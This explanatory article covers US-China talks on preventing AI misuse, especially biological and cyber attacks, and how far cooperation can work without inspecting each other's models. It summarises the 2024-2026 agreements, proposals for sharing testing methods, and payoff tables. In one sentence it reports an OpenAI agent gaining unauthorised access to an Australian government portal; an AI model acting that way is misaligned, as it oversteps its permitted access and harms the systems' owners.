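# International agreements on AI misuse and biological threats: cooperation without verification

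## What cooperation without verification means

International agreements on AI misuse are arrangements between governments to stop people from using artificial intelligence to help carry out attacks, especially biological and cyber attacks. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have started to discuss one. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country would gain a right to inspect the other's models. The exchange is to take place within a dialogue that has no mechanism for verification or enforcement, as *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026)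 pointed out a few days earlier.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If that holds for every kind of cooperation, rivals that keep their models closed to each other can do little together, but it may hold only for some kinds. The question is how far states can reduce the danger of AI misuse through shared norms, testing methods, incident warnings and screening rules without letting rivals inspect their models.

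### The technology and the people who control it

These discussions involve two kinds of AI system. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. A researcher might specify a target that a protein should bind to, and the tool returns a candidate sequence or a predicted structure.

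The two kinds of system raise different worries. A language model might help somebody with little training, because it explains and troubleshoots in ordinary words. A design tool mostly helps people who already know a good deal, because its output is a string of letters that someone still has to turn into a molecule and test in a laboratory, but it might help them make something that does not exist in nature. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Chan lists protein-engineering tools and platforms for designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) among the especially high-risk tools. The distinction between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear, because a language model can now operate a design tool on a user's behalf. Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much having a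 tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, and they disagree about how large it is.

Governments sign agreements, but companies build most of the models and choose the safeguards against misuse. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. To stop a model from helping with an attack, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or check who its customers are. Much of this protection is lost with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove the safeguards. The best open-weight language models are Chinese. University laboratories make many biological design tools and often release their weights too.

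State testing institutes act as intermediaries between companies and governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developer. The United States set up a similar body in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A group of Chinese institutions formed a looser counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the same year.

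DNA suppliers matter because a dangerous sequence harms nobody until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from firms such as Twist Bioscience in California or GenScript, which has large operations in China. These firms can check orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger, a practice called synthesis screening. So a government needs the cooperation of private firms to promise anything useful about misuse. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the collection that Chan opens, argues for this reason that commitments between states are not enough.

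### Verification and its usual tools

Verification is gathering evidence, through agreed methods or a state's own, on whether another party is keeping an agreement. Arms control has three long-standing tools for it. In a declaration, a state reports what it holds and where. In an on-site inspection, foreign officials check in person whether the report is true. "National technical means" are satellites, listening posts and other intelligence systems that a state runs on its own, without asking the other side's permission.

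These tools work best together. A declaration gives inspectors something specific to check, and satellites help find what the declaration left out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices the civilian use of nuclear material, uses both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its methods as accounting for declared material, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. A government's refusal to cooperate with inspectors is also informative. In nuclear matters, other states can presume a violation when this happens, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out.

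The same study applies the scheme to AI. A verifier would have to confirm that declared models came from the training runs their owners describe, that they pass whatever tests the agreement sets, and that nobody is using undeclared computing power, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. The human sources could be in use fairly soon, but the technical ones will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

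Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete system of this kind would leave a gap. Proving that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test does not show that the threshold is right, or that the test measures the danger people were worried about.

Verification-free cooperation is cooperation whose terms give no party a right to inspect another's models or facilities. The name is a little misleading, because the parties can still gather information about each other. They continue to spy, and they can run black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, on any model a rival has released to the public.

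### Why states and companies keep model internals closed

A model's internals are its weights, training data, code and internal activity. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Internal activity means the calculations the model performs as it runs. An inspector would want access to the internals because a model's answers show only how it behaved on the questions somebody thought to ask. The internals might also show what the model learned from and whether the version being tested is the version in use.

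The most obvious reason to refuse inspection is the risk of theft. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, an inspector who copies a model's weights leaves with the model itself and needs only computers to run it. A rival could then have the same capability without paying to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the largest models run to terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to spot than with smaller files, but this probably wouldn't reassure a security agency much.

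Training data and code are commercial secrets too, because they contain the methods that distinguish a company from its competitors. Even if a government agreed to inspections, its companies or its own trade secret laws might obstruct them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats verification as a technical problem but acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit verification before technical ones do.

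Armed forces also want AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and support command, among other uses Lonergan lists, and a military model may share most of its internals with a commercial one. Opening such a model to inspection would show a rival what it can do and help the rival look for inputs that make it fail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that worries about access, security and relative advantage will affect any US-China discussion of AI safety, and these worries are reasonable for either government.

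All of these reasons make inspection burdensome. Inspection is also less informative because software is easy to copy and hide. A developer could show inspectors a compliant model and run another one elsewhere, or retrain the approved model after they left. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to control.

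That is less true of the very largest projects. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on an analysis indicating that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It is unknown whether they could detect a smaller one, and researchers have done little work on active concealment. Running or altering a finished model takes far less equipment. Inspection therefore suits rules about training very large models much better than rules about how people use them afterwards, which is when most misuse happens.

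The refusal is not absolute. A company that has published its weights no longer has to protect them, although it usually keeps its training data and code private. Researchers are also looking for ways to check claims about a model without exposing it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort these methods into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that they vary in maturity. For now, if a government insists on access to model internals, its rivals have strong reasons to refuse.

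### Four things an agreement can cover

How much this matters depends on what the parties promise. An agreement on AI and weapons might cover a state's own weapons programme, misuse by non-state actors, how developers test and safeguard their models, or the models' capabilities.

The need for verification is high when the concern is a state's own weapons programme. Suppose a government promises not to use AI to develop biological weapons, and one of its military laboratories then uses an AI design tool to alter a pathogen. The laboratory gains most if nobody finds out, so it has a strong reason to conceal the work, and the government's promise is poor evidence that the work is not happening. States nonetheless agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system.

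Misuse by non-state actors (people or groups who act without a government's authority) is different because each government has its own reasons to prevent it. If a terrorist cell asks a Chinese model for help with an attack, Beijing will want the model to refuse, whatever Washington does. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two governments, at their Beijing summit in May 2026, planned a protocol of best practices to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models. An agreement of this kind comes closer to being self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, even without outside punishment.

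Verification may still have a place here. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. One state's careful safeguards then do little good if the other's are weak. Baker and colleagues similarly note that, for some risks, a side that complies alone takes on the burden but barely reduces the danger. In this case, a partner probably has more to fear from neglect than from deceit. Each state therefore needs evidence that the other's safeguards work, and an outsider can get at least some of it by prompting the model.

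With safety practice, by which specialists mean what developers and governments do to prevent misuse, including testing, safeguards, access rules, incident reporting and screening, everything turns on whether the parties exchange methods or promise to use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens, could be one of the most valuable results of US-China talks. If a Chinese institute sends over such a test, American researchers can try it on their own models and see whether it is any good. They do not need to know what the Chinese do with it. (They may still hesitate to send one back, because a good test for a dangerous ability can double as a description of it.)

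A promise to run the tests is different, because a government that holds its own companies to it will want to know that its rival does the same. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must measure how far each new leading model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model on a large scale. This takes time, and a company that skips it gets to market sooner.

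Agreements that limit capability need verification most. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. A state that stops while its rival secretly carries on may lose an advantage it cannot win back. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he did not know whether to support a pause, and asked in reply, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

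### The form an agreement can take

A treaty binds its members in international law, normally after each has ratified it. A political commitment is a public statement of what governments intend, and it creates no legal duty. In 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A technical standard specifies in more detail how to do something, such as how to run a safety test or which DNA orders a supplier should hold for closer review. Companies can adopt a standard without any government signing anything.

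A confidence-building measure is a voluntary or politically agreed exchange of information to reduce suspicion. Lonergan places the new US-China dialogue in this category and says it is not arms control. The same is true of the channel for reporting serious AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents it should be used for.

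The legal strength of an agreement does not determine whether it includes verification. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspectors. The Stockholm Document of 1986 had no legal force, yet under it 35 states of Europe and North America agreed to give notice of large military exercises and to let one another inspect their territory. The exchange that Bessent described is a confidence-building measure about safety practice and covers only methods. It is therefore among the promises that least need verification, but it also commits the two governments to very little.

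## What the United States and China have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024 and have mostly agreed to keep talking. They held their first formal meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that the Chinese account of the meeting showed very limited consensus and no agreement.

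The two governments later agreed to hold a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it never took place. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

Part of the trouble was probably that the two sides wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington. The Americans, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Talks that one side values as a sign of good relations are easy to drop when relations worsen, as they did in 2025, when Donald Trump returned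 to office in January and escalated a trade war with China.

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on one point before Biden left office. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It concerns the two states' own conduct, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. But neither had shown any wish to let software launch its missiles, so the promise probably required little change from either.

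### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again at a two-day summit in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", as The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) reported.

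Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more specific, describing the planned protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The focus on non-state actors was a considerable change from Geneva, where the Americans had included the Chinese state among the possible misusers, and it gave the two governments a concern they could more easily share. China confirmed less. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, but his remarks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) do not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

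Serious work seems to have begun only in the weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington. On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described these as incidents that threaten national security and quoted Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the ...". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not affect American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

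The American idea in September was for laboratories to police their own safeguards. This left the two governments little to negotiate except how to tell each other when something went wrong.

The Manhattan meeting was a round of trade talks, and AI shared the agenda with tariff cuts and plans for a trade council. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials had taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in Geneva in 2024. That probably helped, since the trade talks were active and had both leaders' attention, but a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

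On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was at best half right about China, since Xi told him the same day that the two sides could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) also reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

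### The two texts of 26 September

The White House published its account of the visit late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted the passages on AI from both. The passages match almost word for word, which suggests that officials from the two countries had agreed on the wording. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and include an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

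The differences are small. In the American version the two countries have "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese one they agree on its establishment. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have kept only the American promise. (The word "next" implies an earlier exchange, presumably the one in Manhattan.)

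The two governments also used different names for the technology. The American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, while the Chinese text uses AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump had adopted it to replace "artificial intelligence" in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and continued to use AI. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but it could become awkward if the governments ever have to decide whether a crime committed with an ordinary chatbot counts as an "SI incident".

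The texts' omissions matter more than their contents. The passages on AI do not cover testing models, non-state actors, biology or cyber attacks. Bessent's protocol from May is also missing. The texts do not define an incident for the channel, set a deadline for reporting one, or name an office at either end. Berkowitz added that nobody knew what kinds of notification each side would give the other, although some people were already comparing the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

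In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, and Beijing might then be less likely to treat the intrusion as an attack. But the company would first have to notice the intrusion and report it to Washington. Neither text deals with companies or obliges a government to use the channel.

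Officials may also be confused about which line to use. During the same visit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. An AI system's intrusion into a military network would seem to fall under both arrangements.

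Trump could plausibly accept this text two days after ruling out guardrails because it does not restrict what a company may build or release.

### Trump's objection and the companies' accord

On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The next day Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead. In the same remarks, reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways".

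It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Taken literally, it rejects a dialogue that the White House had announced three days earlier. It may instead mean that Trump objects to joint rules that would slow American companies down, but does not mind officials exchanging information. This milder reading fits later events better, because Bessent kept preparing the dialogue and Trump did not stop him. But a Chinese official deciding how much to disclose through the new channel could reasonably have worried that Trump was rejecting the dialogue itself.

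Trump's domestic AI policy also relied on voluntary cooperation. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Trump was due to meet the heads of several AI companies on the afternoon of 29 September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the meeting would be about balancing innovation with oversight. In October, six American companies agreed to a voluntary accord.

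An accord of this kind cannot bind Beijing or any Chinese developer. It also shows a limit on what Washington can offer in return for Chinese promises, because a government that only asks its companies to submit models for testing cannot assure another government that they will. Washington can explain how the testing works and share what it has learned, which is about as far as Bessent went in November.

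### Shenzhen

By late October the two sides were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI an outcome of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The meeting was planned for 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that it would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods of testing models before release and practices for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. The Straits Times reported that he also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

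Two claims of agreement came out of Shenzhen. The first is very thin, since it rests on an interview Trump gave to the American network NBC. He said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, that both had a strong interest in it, and that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Euronews reported the disagreement in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's reported position was more consistent. He asked the two countries to address the security risks of AI together and to keep the technology under human control, as he had in Washington.

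On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him, and his wording varied. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later referred only to launching a major operation.

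A rule about every military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own target or a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, it would affect neither, and the armed forces of either country could probably accept it without changing much. Even this narrower rule goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments endorsed the Lima wording, whereas the source for this agreement is Bessent's description of a conversation. The agreement would also be at least as hard to check as the Lima statement, since an outsider watching an attack cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it.

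### What is promised, what one side describes, and what is in operation

The dialogue has advanced further than the other arrangements, because officials have held at least one exchange, in September. It is unclear whether they held the next one in November. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and the two governments may count that as the November exchange. But neither BigGo Finance nor AsiaOne described a separate session of officials, and Bessent did not mention one in his reported remarks after the trip. There is also no public sign that the two sides have exchanged a test or a document on testing.

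The incident channel is further behind. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government appears to have published a threshold for sending an alert or named the people who would answer one. Without these, an official in a crisis would have to improvise. The table sorts the main results as of early December 2026.

| Result | Basis | State |
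|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Statements by both governments | Promised |
| Dialogue on AI | Statements by both governments | In operation since September 2026; November round not established |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | Promised; no public sign that it is working |
| Protocol on non-state actors (May 2026) | Bessent's account | Described by one side; absent from the September texts |
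| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech | Described by one side, as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview | Described by one side; undefined |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Described by one side; scope unclear |

Bessent is the only source for the two items closest to the problem of misuse, the protocol and the exchange of testing methods. His account could be accurate, since Xi's call to guard against "misuse or malicious use" is compatible with both, and a government may well discuss such things without publicizing them. But neither country has made a public commitment to either item that the other could later hold it to.

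### Biology, cyber attacks and chips

Biology is almost absent from the official record. It does not appear in the September passages on AI or in Bessent's reported remarks of 10 and 20 November. A protocol on non-state actors would presumably cover an attempt to make a pathogen, but neither government has said so publicly. Chinese specialists outside government have been more direct. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that small groups, or even individuals, could gain capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and argues that neither country benefits from this. It treats cyber attacks as a different kind of danger, because one government could mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation by the other.

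The incident channel might help with that kind of mistake. But Bessent has also publicly cited cyber attacks as a reason to compete with China. In his CNBC interview he said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber attacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may be right about the models, since many of them are open-weight. If American officials think so, safeguards on Chinese open-weight models would presumably be near the top of the agenda for a dialogue on misuse, but there is no public evidence that the two sides have discussed them.

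The competition continued during the week of the summit. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence, although Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few.

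Chinese officials had complained about such restrictions in Geneva, and in September the Americans got a text on AI by leaving chips out of the discussion. The summit went ahead despite the new measures, so Beijing also seems prepared, for now, to treat AI and chips separately. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought that the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would test how long the friendlier mood could last. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have to discuss the tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires in January, which will leave less time for AI.

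## The case for cooperating without verification

Some American and Chinese specialists think talks without inspection are the right way to deal with misuse, at least at first. They argue that each government has its own reasons to keep non-state actors from misusing its models. Each also benefits from its rival's safeguards, because an epidemic that began with help from one country's models could reach the other. A government that promised safeguards and secretly left them out would save some money but expose its own people.

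The race to build the most capable AI looks different. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) They set out the usual case for racing, which they reject, as a table of payoffs for two countries. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The way Trump talks is close to this usual case. Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

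If those are the payoffs, a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can verify it. The case for cooperating without verification is that safeguards against misuse have different payoffs.

### What the proposals ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange best practices instead of negotiating. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, Schonander is a former American diplomat, and the Brookings Institution published their article in July. They would start with a few technical risks: AI help with cyber attacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Government experts would meet regularly to share how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them. The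 two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent came up.

Under this plan, neither side adopts a safeguard in return for the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms", and they would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The experts could discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but the Americans should not press China to give up such models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo hopes the governments will define red lines in areas such as biosecurity and AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much of the next phase. Red lines and limits on release might follow once the exchanges have built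 some trust.

They model any understanding that comes out of the talks on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They say Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and neither made his restraint depend on the other's. The precedent shows that two rivals can publicly affirm a policy that each already prefers. It is weaker evidence that talks can change what either does, since keeping that promise required little of either.

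MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of parallel action from Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan expects each government to reduce the risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Talks can make both governments better at this and let each see roughly what the other is doing. He does not ask either to trust the other's intentions, and by confidence he means confidence that the other side understands the technology and its dangers. An American official can't just take a Chinese official's word that Beijing tests for some danger, but in Sheehan's experience dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has seriously thought about it.

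This evidence is limited but easy to obtain, and it shows what a country's experts understand more than how the country behaves. Sheehan concedes that it does not guarantee action and that his approach may prove insufficient. It also requires delegates who can answer technical questions. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mostly diplomats, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) recommend safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing may have sent mostly diplomats because it also concluded that technical talks would reveal this information.

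Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an article in Foreign Affairs, ask for somewhat more. They want the two countries to agree on a set of severe dangers and to establish best practices jointly, much as Boeing and Airbus compete while meeting shared safety standards. (The comparison is a little generous. Aviation regulators inspect their own manufacturers and largely accept each other's findings, which takes more trust than Washington and Beijing have.)

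Knight and Singer's rule is that countries should share how they look for dangers but not what they find. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safeguards, or how to have language models do part of its work, without revealing the specific tactics that succeed. They could also discuss laboratory studies in which people with different amounts of training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, to test whether AI makes them faster or more accurate. They would discuss laboratory security and the choice of stand-in, but not the ways experts get a model to help. Discussions of safeguards would cover content filters and usage restrictions, which sit outside the model. Knight and Singer exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, so their proposal already allows for countries refusing inspection.

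The most demanding proposal for governments is about biology. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association made seven requests to the international community in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They want mandatory screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them, technical guardrails to protect AI tools for biology from misuse, joint work on assessing new biological risks, and standards for overseeing research that could be used for good or harm. They also want frameworks to guard against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, which they think nobody should ever create. Finally, they ask governments to treat misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority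 and to keep training biosecurity specialists.

None of the seven involves inspecting another country. Each state would write its own screening rules, in line with its own laws. The statement does not discuss states' own weapons programmes. Neither organisation can bind a government, but the Chinese association's secretary-general signed a text containing the word "mandatory", so the idea is probably respectable among Chinese arms control specialists.

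### When each industry adds to the danger

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the cost of safeguards. Suppose two states each have an AI industry, which they can guard by making the companies adopt misuse safeguards. Each unguarded industry costs each state 10, through the attacks that its models make possible. Guarding its industry costs a state 6 in one version and 14 in the other.

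| What the two states do | A state's loss if guarding costs 6 | A state's loss if guarding costs 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Both guard | 6 | 14 |
| It guards, its rival does not | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 14 = 24 |
| Its rival guards, it does not | 10 | 10 |
| Neither guards | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If safeguards cost 6 and the rival guards, a state loses 6 by guarding and 10 by not guarding. If the rival does not guard, the state loses 16 by guarding and 20 by not guarding. Guarding saves it 4 in either case, so it doesn't need to know what the rival is doing. Both states therefore guard, and each loses 6 instead of the 20 it would lose if neither guarded. A state that secretly dropped its safeguards would save 6 but lose 10, so it has no reason to cheat.

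An agreement between such states would be self-enforcing and would need no verification. Even though each state would guard anyway, they would probably still have reason to make an agreement, because governments do not know their exact payoffs. A government may underestimate the danger or lack a good way to test for it, and talks can help with both.

When guarding costs 14, the same reasoning favors not guarding. If the rival guards, a state loses 14 by guarding and only 10 by not guarding. If the rival does not guard, the losses are 24 and 20. Either way, the state saves 4 by leaving its industry unguarded. Both states reason like this and each loses 20, although each would lose only 14 if both guarded. The two racing countries face the same dilemma. A promise to guard is worth little unless each state can notice a breach and respond to it, and a state that means to break its promise has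 good reason to lie, because its rival's safeguards are worth 10 to it.

A state guards of its own accord whenever guarding costs less than 10. Between 10 and 20, both states would gain if both guarded, but each is tempted to let the other do it. Above 20, guarding is not worthwhile even if both do it.

So an exchange of methods can also change each state's incentives. If better tests and filters from the other side bring the cost of guarding down from 14 to 9, each state will guard for its own sake, and nobody has to verify anything. This may be the best argument for MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, though they do not put it this way. It applies to safeguards that are expensive because they are clumsy, but not to one like withholding a model's weights, which is expensive for a Chinese company because it means giving up the way it wins users.

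The example also assumes that each industry's lapses hurt both states equally. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (May 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander defended a similar assumption, repeating two other scholars' point that a cyber attack on Chinese manufacturing could disrupt the world about as much as Covid did. If a state expects most of the damage from its own companies' models to fall on its rival, guarding saves it less than 10. If guarding saves it less than 6, it stops guarding even in the version of the example where guarding is less of a burden.

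### When the weakest industry sets the danger

The safety arbitrage that Chan warns about changes the payoffs, because attackers can go to whichever industry is unguarded. Suppose each state now loses 20 if either industry is unguarded, and the same 20 if both are.

| What the two states do | A state's loss if guarding costs 6 | A state's loss if guarding costs 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Both guard | 6 | 14 |
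| It guards, its rival does not | 20 + 6 = 26 | 20 + 14 = 34 |
| It does not guard, whatever its rival does | 20 | 20 |

Each state now does best by copying its rival, so if both guard or neither does, neither gains by changing course alone. A state's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to its rival guarding. When guarding costs 6, its expected loss from guarding is 6 + 20(1 − *p*), or 26 − 20*p*. Its loss from not guarding is 20, so guarding is better when *p* is above 0.3. When guarding costs 14, the expected loss from guarding is 34 − 20*p*, and *p* has to be above 0.7.

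Wagman's claim that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained holds in this example, but the confidence required can be as low as 30 per cent. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing makes its companies adopt safeguards. Washington would not adopt safeguards itself, whether they cost 6 or 14. Technical talks, newly published Chinese rules and a few black-box tests of Chinese models then raise its estimate to 50 per cent. If safeguards cost 6, this is enough for Washington to adopt them without inspections. If they cost 14, it still needs much better evidence, and inspection may be the only way to get it.

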